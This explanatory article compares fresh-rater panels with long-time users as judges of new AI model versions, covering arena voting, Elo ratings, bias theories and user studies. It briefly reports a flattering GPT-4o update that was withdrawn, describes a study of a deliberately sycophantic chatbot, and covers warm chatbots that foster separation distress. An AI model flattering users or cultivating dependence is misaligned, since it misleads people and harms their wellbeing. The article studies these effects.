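# Fresh-rater panels and habituated users as judges of competing AI model versions

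## Two kinds of judges for a new model version

Fresh-rater panels and habituated users are two sources of human judgement that an AI developer can use when choosing between versions of a model. A fresh rater has never used the product, while a habituated user has expectations, tastes and working habits formed through long use of one product or version. Typically, the product is a chatbot, and the developer must decide whether to replace the old version with a new one, keep the old one or offer both. Automated tests help where answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and much of programming. To judge tone, clarity and general usefulness, the developer needs people and must choose which people to ask.

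The choice of judges matters in practice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company shipped and then withdrew a flattering update that trial users liked but some expert testers found slightly off. A few months later, in August 2025, regular users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

### Where the verdicts come from

An arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Nobody pays the voters. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Two years later,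 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes and 10 million visitors a month. Developers also use the site before releasing a model, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that the codenamed models visitors sometimes see are unreleased variants. The French government runs a similar site for a mostly French-speaking public, which had more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, as Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA*.

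A paid crowd panel gives the developer more control over who judges. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, which supplies study participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. The median session took about fifteen minutes.

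Expert panels consist of judges chosen for their knowledge of a subject, writing or model behaviour. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, people from the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, yet the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a verdict depends partly on which expert gives it. OpenAI also has experienced model designers on its staff spend time with each new version before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

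The remaining source of judgments is the platform's own users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers when the product offers a pair, and generate usage data. In a live experiment, or A/B test, the developer randomly assigns real users to different versions and compares the results. Usage data need the most interpretation, because the developer has to infer a user's judgment from behavior such as returning the next day.

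### History, blinding and task

Judges of a new model version differ in whether they have a history with the product, whether the comparison is blinded (they don't learn which version produced which answer), and whether the task is their own. These three properties vary separately, so the two kinds of judges are not necessarily an impartial stranger on a panel who judges blind and a partial regular user who knows exactly what changed.

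Habituated users can judge models blind. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts users with an offer to compare two answers to a question from their own conversation. One answer comes from the model the user was already talking to and the other from a rival, and the application hides both names until the user has chosen. Users will vary in how habituated they are, since they can switch models at any time.

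Raters who are new to a model can still be influenced by its name, so they need blinding too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 paid participants work with a model through a chat page built for the study. An introductory page gave the model's name and scores for its abilities, but the name was false for two thirds of the participants. All did the same set tasks, including drafting a job-application message and inventing funny acronyms. Participants shown a more impressive name than the real one initially rated the model higher than those shown a less impressive one, and the gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the name. No participant had used the test product before, so attachment to it cannot explain the result.

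All eight combinations of the three properties can occur:

| Judge | Version names | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Hidden | Own | A panel member who picks the topic, as in the study by Petrova and colleagues |
| Fresh | Hidden | Set | An accountant who ranks unlabelled spreadsheets in a test like *GDPval* |
| Fresh | Shown | Own | A first-time visitor who picks two named models in the Side by Side mode of Arena |
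| Fresh | Shown | Set | A participant in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues |
| Habituated | Hidden | Own | A regular user of the chat application of Scale AI |
| Habituated | Hidden | Set | A daily user who rates unlabelled answers to a developer's fixed list of questions |
| Habituated | Shown | Own | A subscriber who reads the release notes, then presses thumbs-down on a reply |
| Habituated | Shown | Set | An employee who uses the product daily and runs a checklist through "old" and "new" |

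Real judges fit these rows only loosely. Petrova and colleagues balanced their panel by country, age, ethnicity and politics but not by which assistant people already used, so it almost certainly included regular users of some of the 28 models under test. Participants chose their own topics, but for a paid 15-minute session, so they may not have needed the answers. Blinding can also fail. Morabito and colleagues point out that anonymity works only while the judge cannot recognise a model from its output, and a person who has read the old version's prose every day for a year is the most likely to recognise it.

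### Fresh to what?

A rater can be "fresh" to the version, to the product or to AI assistants in general, and the difference affects what a panel can be expected to do. On release day everyone is new to the new version, but regular users already know the old one, so they don't compare the two on equal terms. People new to the product avoid this imbalance because they know neither version. People new to AI assistants in general are harder to find every year and may not represent the product's customers well.

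People who are new to a product can still be biased judges of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena between pairs of models that never changed. Among voters' first recorded votes, the chance of a "both are bad" verdict on the same pair rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that a voter arrived. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these first votes must belong to people returning from another connection. Later arrivals had probably used better AI elsewhere and judged the models by that standard. A recruit who uses a competitor's assistant all day may similarly favour whichever version resembles it.

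General inexperience with chatbots does not seem to protect raters from the influence of reputation either. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, how often participants used chatbots did not detectably change the effect of the displayed name, though a sample of 162 may be too small to detect a moderate difference.

### Relative and absolute verdicts

A relative verdict is a judgement that one answer is better than another, such as choosing the left answer in an arena. An absolute verdict is a judgement of whether an answer is good enough by a standard in the judge's mind, such as pressing thumbs-down. Chiang and colleagues built their arena on relative verdicts because they doubted they could get thousands of strangers to use the same grading scale.

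Chen and colleagues give a simple model of how a voter chooses between two answers or rejects both. The voter perceives the answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and accepts only answers that reach a threshold r. If both qualities fall below r, the voter rejects both answers. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. Suppose the new version's answer has quality 6 and the old version's has quality 5. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the new version. If the same voter's threshold later rises to 7, they vote "both are bad", although neither answer has changed and the new one is still better.

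So when a developer compares this month's thumbs-down rate with last year's, the difference reflects a change in users' standards as well as in the model. Asking people to choose between the versions at the same moment avoids that problem, but the winner may still be inadequate. Termignon and colleagues add that a side-by-side choice can hide qualities that are hard to contrast in two answers, such as factual completeness, safety or longer-term usefulness.

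### From votes to ratings

Most arenas turn relative verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the two strengths. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Results against common opponents then let a site rank models that have rarely or never been compared directly.

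Published leaderboards usually stretch these strengths onto the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant that sets the zero point. With ratings R_A and R_B the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If a new version rates 100 points above the old one, the odds in its favour are 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1. Its expected score is therefore 1.78 / 2.78, or about 64%, with a tie counting as half a win. Conversely, a developer who collects 1,000 votes with no ties and finds 640 for the new version can report a lead of about 100 points. With only two versions, the rating difference gives the same information as the percentage.

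A model's lead on a leaderboard can be smaller than its rank suggests. In September 2025, Scale AI ranked GPT-5 Chat first with 1,113 points and the older GPT-4.1 tied for third with 1,069. That 44-point gap gives GPT-5 Chat an expected score of about 56% against GPT-4.1.

The basic formula also gives each model a single strength for all voters. If 64% of newcomers and 45% of regulars prefer a new version, a pool with equal numbers of votes from each group gives it 54.5% of the vote. That is a lead of about 31 rating points, which describes neither group. The rating therefore depends on the mix of voters as well as on the models.

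### The trade-off

The case for using fresh raters is that they avoid adaptation bias, the part of a verdict that comes from being used to one version and does not reflect how well either version would serve the user in sustained use. A regular user may have learnt to phrase requests in a way that suits the old version, get worse answers from the new one for a week, and blame the new one. A fresh rater has no such habits. But much of what regular users complain about is not adaptation bias under this definition. If the new version handles their work less well, and would still do so after months of practice, their preference for the old one is evidence that it serves them better.

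A fresh panel risks losing ecological validity, the closeness of a test's tasks, stakes, context and duration to those of real use. Conversations in the early Chatbot Arena data averaged 1.3 turns. Those of the paid panel used by Petrova and colleagues had a median of six, and the researchers concede that short conversations cannot show whether a model keeps a consistent persona or deteriorates over a long exchange. Termignon and colleagues suspect that arena visitors write short prompts to test a model rather than to get something done, and that they hold back confidential work because the site may publish it. Expert panels can take on longer and more realistic assignments, but an expert who grades a finished document has not had to use the assistant that wrote it day to day.

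Fresh raters also have style bias, a preference for length, formatting, warmth or confidence regardless of how correct or useful an answer is. Users in the middle of their own conversations have it too. Among such users at Scale AI, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was that much shorter. Users may have preferred some of the longer answers because they were more complete, so these figures do not measure the bias itself.

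A developer who replaces habituated users with fresh raters therefore avoids the bias of habit but loses what people learn from long use. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much habit distorts the users' judgments and how much their experience reveals. The hypothetical split of 64% and 45% could mean that habituated users are still adjusting to a change, in which case the developer should release the new version and wait. It could equally mean that they have found a fault that a fifteen-minute conversation doesn't reveal, in which case the developer should hold the new version back.

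## A model of what each judge's verdict contains

Psychologists and economists have several theories of how using a product changes people's judgement of it, many of them illustrated with goods such as beer, music and health insurance. The theories differ on whether a regular user will favour the old version and whether hiding the version names would affect the user's verdict.

### Standards that move with experience

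Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, holds that people judge things against a reference level formed by past experience. Chen and colleagues apply it to AI and point out that the reference comes from the whole category, so experience with a rival assistant counts too. In a simple version of the theory, a person with reference level A judges an answer of quality x as

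J(x) = k(x − A)

where k is the person's sensitivity to quality. A year of better and better assistants raises A, and the person then rates both versions lower. The preference between them, however, is

J(new) − J(old) = k(new − old)

in which A no longer appears. So the theory predicts harsher absolute verdicts but steady relative ones.

Getting used to something can also lower k. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define the term as a weakening of the feelings that good and bad circumstances produce. *Adaptation to Income Over Time* contrasts this kind of desensitisation with a rising reference level. A lower k makes the two versions seem more alike, so the vote moves towards 50% without changing which version wins.

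### Habit as skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, explain habits without assuming that tastes change. Their main example is a person who wants more good music the more they hear. In their model, listening builds "consumption capital", a stock of skill that makes each further hour more rewarding. If t is time spent listening and S is skill, the listener's appreciation is M(t, S), and earlier appreciation adds to S. A regular chatbot user may likewise get more from an hour with the old version because they have learnt how to phrase requests for it and which of its answers to check.

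The same reasoning explains resistance to change. Stigler and Becker argue that older people respond less than younger people to a permanent change because their skills suit the old conditions and they have fewer years to profit from new skills. Regular users and newcomers differ in much the same way when a version changes, even if they want the same things from an assistant. The argument also implies that a user who expects another version in three months has little reason to master the current one.

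Evidence for habit in ordinary consumption is mixed. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found none in American households' yearly food spending. Auer (2026), using scanner data on household purchases, traces most failures of the standard model to the way prices relate to product characteristics, and finds that accounting for habit helps only once the prices fit. Both results are weak evidence about prompting, which is a skill more like playing an instrument than buying groceries. Auer's theoretical point is more applicable. When some characteristics of a product are habit-forming, a choice reflects past consumption as well as present enjoyment, so an analyst who attributes it to present enjoyment alone will misread it.

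### Attachment to the familiar

Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) describes adaptive preferences, which form when people adjust their wants to what they can have. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because it cannot reach them, so its dislike is a poor reason for giving them to someone else. A user whose assistant could never handle long documents may have stopped wanting help with them, and will then give a new version too little credit for handling them well.

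Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 economics students hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students were told that one of the options was the existing arrangement, and others were not. Extrapolating from the answers, the researchers estimated that an option chosen 50% of the time without that description would be chosen 59% of the time with it. The effect was weaker when people had a strong preference, so it should matter most when two model versions are close in quality.

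One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Suppose a new version is 3 points better on accuracy and 2 points worse on warmth. A newcomer who weighs both equally finds it 1 point better overall. A regular user who treats the old version as the baseline and counts losses double scores the new one 3 − 4 = −1 and keeps the old one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that did not mention gains or losses, so loss aversion cannot be the whole explanation.

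Samuelson and Zeckhauser's business examples suggest that much of this loyalty depends on knowing which product is which. In 1980 the brewer Schlitz ran televised tests in which it served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 people who had sworn that they drank at least two six-packs of Budweiser a week. Between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. More of them should have chosen Budweiser if years of drinking it had given them a taste for it, but the tests were advertising, and guessing would also produce a result near 50%. A few years later Coca-Cola changed its recipe after drinkers, including loyal ones, preferred the new taste in blind tests. When both were sold under their own names, the old recipe outsold the new by three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to loyalty to the status quo, though people who bought Coke by the can also had more time than tasters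 to tire of the new recipe's sweeter taste.

Mere exposure is a simpler process. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposes that repeated exposure to something is enough to make a person like it more. Some of the evidence comes from word pairs such as "able" and "unable". In 126 of 154 pairs, the word that most students found more favourable was also the more common one. People may talk more about things they like, so Zajonc also relies on experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words. Later experiments suggest that liking rises with repetition and then often falls. Zajonc warns that ordinary contact mixes exposure with reward. This applies to chatbots, because a person who has used one every day for a year has also had a year of help from it.

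### Where the predictions conflict

| Process | Effect on a choice between old and new | If version names are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rising reference level | None, though both versions get lower ratings | No difference |
| Desensitisation | Moves the vote towards 50% | No difference |
| Habit as skill | Favours the old version until the user has relearnt | Persists if judges work with the versions, weaker if they only read answers |
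| Adaptive preference | Undervalues what only the new version can do | Persists |
| Status quo bias | Favours the version known to be the current one | Mostly disappears |
| Mere exposure | Favours the familiar style, perhaps until it bores | Persists |

The sharpest conflict is over what happens after a developer withdraws the old version. Loss aversion predicts that users will miss it. Adaptive preference predicts that they will come to want what the new version offers and find fault with the old one. Both could be right at different times. Users who think that protest might bring the old version back have no reason to talk themselves out of wanting it, so their preferences may adapt only once they accept that it is gone for good.

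The theories also lead to different predictions about the heaviest users. If habit is a skill, these users should be the most reluctant to switch, but if liking falls after many exposures, some of them should be the first to welcome a change. Averaging all regular users together could hide both groups.

A side-by-side choice does not always protect against a shifted reference either. In Helson's theory the reference cancels out, but under loss aversion it determines which differences count as losses, so shifting it can reverse the choice.

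### The parts of a verdict

An equation helps to keep these processes apart. Let p be the share of judges who prefer the new version. The log-odds of that preference is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive when the new version wins and negative when it loses. This is the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures the gap between two competitors. On it,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = V + S + E + N

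V is the lasting difference in value between the versions that a person can detect without long experience. S is style pull, the effect of style bias on the vote. E is the effect of exposure to the old version and is zero for fresh raters. N is the effect of visible version names and is zero in a blinded comparison. N can differ between fresh raters and habituated users, since a name means more to someone who knows the product.

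Log-odds are easier to add than percentages. A shift of −0.28 takes a version from 50% to 43%, but from 90% only to 87%. Adding the terms is still a simplification, because style may matter more to a newcomer than to someone who has seen the same flourish many times.

V also assumes that people have a settled preference once they have adjusted. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, examined when this holds for consumers with a class of simple habits. Pollak found that one consistent set of preferences can explain their long-run purchases only if those purchases could also come from preferences in which each good contributes separately to satisfaction. These consumers divide a budget among goods, so the result does not transfer directly to chatbots, but it does show that "what users would prefer in the long run" may have no single answer.

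The exposure effect E has three parts:

E = D + L + F

- D is distortion. The user is attached to the old version, or the product has shaped the user's taste so that its own manner seems the natural one.
- L is learning. After many uses a person knows faults and strengths that a short trial would not reveal, such as a habit of inventing references in one answer out of forty.
- F is fit. The user has built skills, saved prompts and routines around the old version and gets better work out of it.

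Only distortion is plainly bias. Learning makes a verdict better informed, though a regular user has learnt mainly about the old version and may not know the hidden faults of the new one. Learning can favour either version, depending on what the user has discovered. Fit is a real advantage while it lasts. If a week of practice would restore it on the new version, the developer should count its loss as a one-off disadvantage of switching. If the new version cannot support the user's way of working at all, the loss is permanent and the developer should include it in the comparison.

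Samuelson and Zeckhauser sort the explanations of status quo bias in a similar way. Some are rational responses to switching costs, which resemble fit, or to uncertainty about an untried option, which relates to learning. The others are psychological commitment to an earlier choice and misperceptions such as loss aversion, both of which count as distortion here.

Their study of health insurance at Harvard shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The researchers treated newly enrolled employees as a control group free of status quo bias, much as a developer might treat a fresh panel. In the youngest age group, 6% of new enrollees chose the older Blue Cross plan, compared with 27% of those who had enrolled before 1980. In the oldest group, the figures were 25% and 50%. Samuelson and Zeckhauser read the gap as strong evidence of bias. But Blue Cross let members choose their own doctor, so someone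 who left could lose a doctor they had seen for ten years. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same freedom appeared, 466 members of the standard plan moved to it within a year. Long-standing members were evidently willing to switch when they could keep their doctors.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks fresh raters and habituated users to compare two versions, hiding the versions' names from some judges and showing them to others. The percentages below are invented and show the share preferring the new version, with log-odds in brackets.

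| Judges | Blinded | Labelled | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | 55% (0.20) | 60% (0.41) | +0.20 |
| Habituated users | 48% (−0.08) | 35% (−0.62) | −0.54 |
| Exposure gap | −0.28 | −1.02 | |

The differences come from unrounded figures, which is why 0.41 minus 0.20 appears as 0.20.

When the names are hidden, habituated users are 0.28 less favourable to the new version than fresh raters, or about 49 points on the Elo scale. Showing the names makes fresh raters more favourable to the new version, perhaps because they assume that newer is better. It makes habituated users less favourable, because they see that the developer is about to replace something they like. This label effect among habituated users is about 94 Elo points, nearly twice the gap between the two groups when the names are hidden.

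A developer who ran only the two most convenient tests, a blinded panel and a labelled poll of subscribers, would get 55% and 35%, a difference of −0.82 in log-odds. About two thirds of that difference comes from showing subscribers the names, but the developer might attribute all of it to long use. The poll may still predict the reaction on launch day, when everyone will know that the version has changed, but it is a poor measure of how the answers compare.

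The gap of −0.28 that remains with the names hidden could come entirely from distortion, entirely from learning or entirely from fit. It could also combine effects that partly cancel, such as −0.50 from distortion and +0.22 from learning about the old version's faults.

### Selection among the users who remain

The gap could also arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people start using the old version, of whom 550 would prefer the new one in a blinded comparison and 450 the old one. A year later, 360 of the 450 are still customers, or 80%. The other group liked the product less, and only 332 of the 550 remain, or about 60%. Among the 692 remaining customers, 48% prefer the new version, down from 55% of the original 1,000.

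If a share r₁ of people who prefer the new version stay and a share r₂ of those who prefer the old one stay, the odds of preferring the new version among those who remain are the original odds multiplied by r₁/r₂, so this selection adds ln(r₁/r₂) to the verdict in log-odds. Here that is ln(0.604/0.80), or −0.28, which accounts for the entire gap.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in Microsoft's live experiments. The people with the most days of exposure to a new feature are probably the most loyal users, so a trend across days of exposure can look like learning when it only reflects which users stayed. Fresh panels are selected too, since some people have never used a product because they tried a rival first and preferred it.

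Whether selection counts as an error depends on the developer's question. The 692 users who stayed are the people who will receive the update, and their preferences are real. But a developer who wants to win back the 308 who left, or attract people like them, will get the wrong answer by asking only those who stayed.

Randomly assigning exposure would remove selection from the estimate. A researcher could recruit people with no history, have a random half use the old version for two months, and then ask everyone to compare both versions blind. The two halves would differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference beyond sampling error would come from the exposure. The researcher would also have to collect verdicts from people who quit partway, or selection would return. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a similar existing method. A company gives a new feature to one random group immediately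 and to another later. Once both groups have the feature, it compares them over the same period, when only their length of exposure differs.

Separating distortion, learning and fit takes further tests, even with random assignment. If fresh raters change their minds when shown a fault that regular users complain about, the complaint reflected learning. If regular users produce better work with the old version, but the advantage shrinks as they practice with the new one, the advantage came from temporary fit. A preference is probably distortion if the work is equally good with both versions and nobody can point to a fault.

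### Does having no history make a verdict unbiased?

Fresh raters are new to only one product. The first-time arena voters studied by Chen and colleagues, for example, probably brought their standards from other products. This weakens the usual argument for fresh panels, that people with no history have nothing to be biased by.

The argument also leaves out sources of bias other than history, such as style and version names, which sway fresh raters too. In the invented example, labels shift fresh raters' verdicts by 0.20, and even their blinded 55% could be partly due to longer answers.

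The argument also wrongly assumes that history adds only bias to a verdict, when it also adds learning and lasting fit. Finally, it assumes that newcomers and regular users want the same things. Newcomers may mostly ask short factual questions while regular users edit long reports, and the version that is better for one task may be worse for the other. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that fresh raters have no attachment to the old version of this particular product.

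### When a fresh panel has the smaller error

Suppose the developer wants to know which version would serve current users better in sustained use, and compares blinded verdicts from both groups. Let B be the misleading part of the exposure effect, made up of distortion and any fit that practice would soon restore. Let K be the informative part, made up of learning and lasting fit. The true answer is then V + K. Fresh raters give V + S, so they are wrong by S − K. Habituated users give V + S + B + K, so they are wrong by S + B. With large samples, a fresh panel is closer to the truth when

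|S − K| < |S + B|

With smaller samples, the developer should square each of these errors and add the sampling variance. For n independent votes, that variance is roughly 1 / (np(1 − p)). A thousand votes near 50% give a standard error of about 0.06, so even with a modest panel, the biases usually matter more than chance.

The result of applying the condition to the invented gap of −0.28 depends on style. The table is based on the assumptions that selection has no effect, that style affects both groups equally, and that what regular users have learnt is accurate for both versions.

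| Style pull | Share of the gap that must be misleading for the fresh panel to be closer |
|---|---|
| 0.10 towards the old version | More than 14% |
| None | More than 50% |
| 0.10 towards the new version | More than 86% |

If style has no pull, the fresh panel is more accurate when more than half of the gap is misleading. Style changes this threshold because it can offset habit or add to it. When the new version has the more attractive style, both groups are drawn to it, but habituated users' attachment to the old version cancels some of that pull. When the old version has the more attractive style, attachment and style both push habituated users toward it, and the fresh panel is more accurate even if most of the gap reflects real experience.

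## Experiments on version labels and repeated use

Whether a fresh panel is the better judge depends on how large the effects of labels, style and exposure are. In the invented example, those sizes were assumed, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured parts of these effects. In one, people compared identical products that carried different labels. In others, people talked to the same chatbot for weeks while researchers tracked how their opinions changed.

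### Identical products labelled "old" and "new"

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people try two versions each of a mouse, a keyboard, a search engine and an AI chatbot. The two versions worked the same way and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers rotated the order of the products, the positions of the two versions and the design that carried each label, so that a general liking for one colour would not be mistaken for a preference for "new". After using both versions, each participant said which they preferred.

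Across the four products, the highest share of people choosing the version labelled "new" was 77% (37 of 48), so the preference for the "new" chatbot may have been weaker. With a sample this small, the margin of error runs from about 63% to 87%. The highest of several results also tends to overstate the typical effect, because it is partly due to luck.

The label affected ratings less consistently than it affected preferences. Participants rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it was called "new". Chatbot ratings followed each person's own preference, and the preferred version scored up to 11.6% higher than the other, although the two were functionally identical. Some participants may have happened to get better replies from one of them, because a chatbot rarely answers the same question twice in the same words. The label also had small effects on performance. People missed the target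 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors on the "new" keyboard.

Identical products make it possible to estimate the label effect N from the earlier equation on its own. With no difference in value or style and no previous use of either version, V, S and E are all zero, and

N = ln(0.77 / 0.23) ≈ 1.21

That is about 210 points on the Elo scale, six times the label effect assumed for fresh raters in the invented example. If the full effect applied to versions that really differ, a new version that only 25% of people would choose in a blind comparison would win 53% of the vote when the versions were labelled. The effect should be smaller when people can judge by real differences, just as status quo bias is weaker when preferences are strong.

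The label swayed participants even though nobody had used these prototypes before and so nobody could be attached to the "old" one. A developer who recruits a fresh panel and then tells it which version is new therefore replaces bias from attachment with bias from the label. Ma and colleagues also measured how readily each participant takes to new technology, and this trait did not protect their judgements from the label.

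The result's apparent conflict with status quo bias probably comes from a difference in what the labels mean to people. Samuelson and Zeckhauser told students that an option was the arrangement they already had, while "old" on an unfamiliar prototype suggests only that something better has replaced it. For a subscriber who has used a chatbot for a year, "old version" has both meanings, so the direction of the label effect is harder to predict.

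Some participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people shifted their preference towards whichever of two identical options they thought the researcher had made. A panel recruited by an AI developer can easily guess that the "new" model is the one the developer hopes to release.

Labels do not always affect judgement after use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers led participants to believe that a computer mouse had AI support. Participants expected to perform better with it, but their performance did not improve, and their ratings of usability and workload did not change. The contrast with Ma and colleagues may be due to the form of the question. A very slight expectation can decide a forced choice between two identical products but may be too weak to change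 a rating. The false model names that Morabito and colleagues displayed also had less effect with use. Hiding names therefore matters most when panels make short side-by-side choices between similar versions, as developers often ask them to do.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

Long use raises a different problem, because people may keep returning to something they enjoy less and less. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "liking", the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. The two usually go together, but experiments on rats suggested that the brain chemical dopamine affects wanting rather than liking, contrary to what most researchers thought in the 1980s. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they still licked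 their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. Wanting then grows even if liking stays the same or declines. They recount a case in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. The users said both were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

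For a developer, a rating given right after a conversation is closer to a measure of liking, while a return visit the next day is closer to a measure of wanting. Usage can therefore rise while satisfaction falls. The analogy has limits, since most daily chatbot users are not addicted and many return because they have work to do.

### A month with a warm or a cold model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to a friendly chatbot for a month. They compared "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as jokes, displays of emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience, with a cooler, more formal manner.

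To produce different degrees of warmth, they altered the open model Llama-3.1-70B from the inside. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer and less likely when subtracted from them. If h is the original activation and v the vector, the altered activation is

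h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how warm or cold the steered model is. The team used five values, from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (the warmest). They chose steering over written instructions such as "be friendly" because users can talk a model out of instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, with little loss of coherence.

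The main experiment began with 2,028 British adults, and the researchers randomly assigned each to a model with a particular level of warmth. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. After each session, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was from 0 to 100. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

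In the first session, people with a warm model rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold model rated theirs. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points a session and those of cold models rose by 0.19. Even at the start, people liked moderately warm models best.

On helpfulness, by contrast, warm models scored 0.22 points higher than cold ones across the month, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and the gap did not change detectably over time. A newcomer's opinion of a warm model would have predicted opinion a month later well for helpfulness but poorly for how engaging the model was.

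A novelty effect, a temporary rise in interest because something is new, is a more plausible explanation for the falling ratings of warm models than dropout. Dropout is unlikely to have caused the decline because 91% of the 1,996 people who had at least one session stayed to the end, and the rate did not differ by type of model.

The rise for cold models may partly reflect what participants were used to. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28. Participants used to such assistants may at first have found a model with λ at −1 unpleasantly cold and then adjusted. If so, some of the initial gap was change aversion, a temporary fall in approval when something familiar changes, even though no participant had used the test product before.

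Attachment moved in a different direction from enjoyment. The researchers' main measure of wanting was separation distress, which is how sad participants said they felt each week that their conversations were over. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may have been a reaction to losing access soon more than a steady growth in attachment.

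Other evidence also suggests attachment. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had had only one session. After a month, people who had used warm models were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used cold ones. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. Exposure to a product had changed what people wanted from products of that kind, and such influence counts as distortion in the earlier model.

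Kirk and colleagues also compared changes in liking and wanting within individuals. In 23% of participants, enjoyment fell while separation distress rose. Giving people a warm model instead of a cold one led to about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people. The classification counts every rise or fall, however small, so it will include many people whose feelings barely changed.

Separation distress may not be the same thing as Robinson and Berridge's "wanting". In their theory, wanting is an urge that cues trigger, and it can grow without any distress. They developed the theory partly to oppose the idea that people take drugs mainly to escape bad feelings. People can also feel sad when something they enjoyed ends. But the month did not seem to do participants much good in other ways. Warm models had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, and the small lift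 in mood after each conversation shrank over the weeks.

### Three weeks with a model that agrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason. It differs from warmth, since an assistant with a cold manner can still tell users that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o that had the same instructions about tone and format and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. The sycophantic version supported those views, the neutral version presented several perspectives, and the challenging version raised objections. A second call to a language model removed any leftover praise or approval from the neutral version's replies.

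In their longest study, 1,364 American adults either used one of these versions for three weeks or used none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each, on topics chosen because approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They did not know which version they had.

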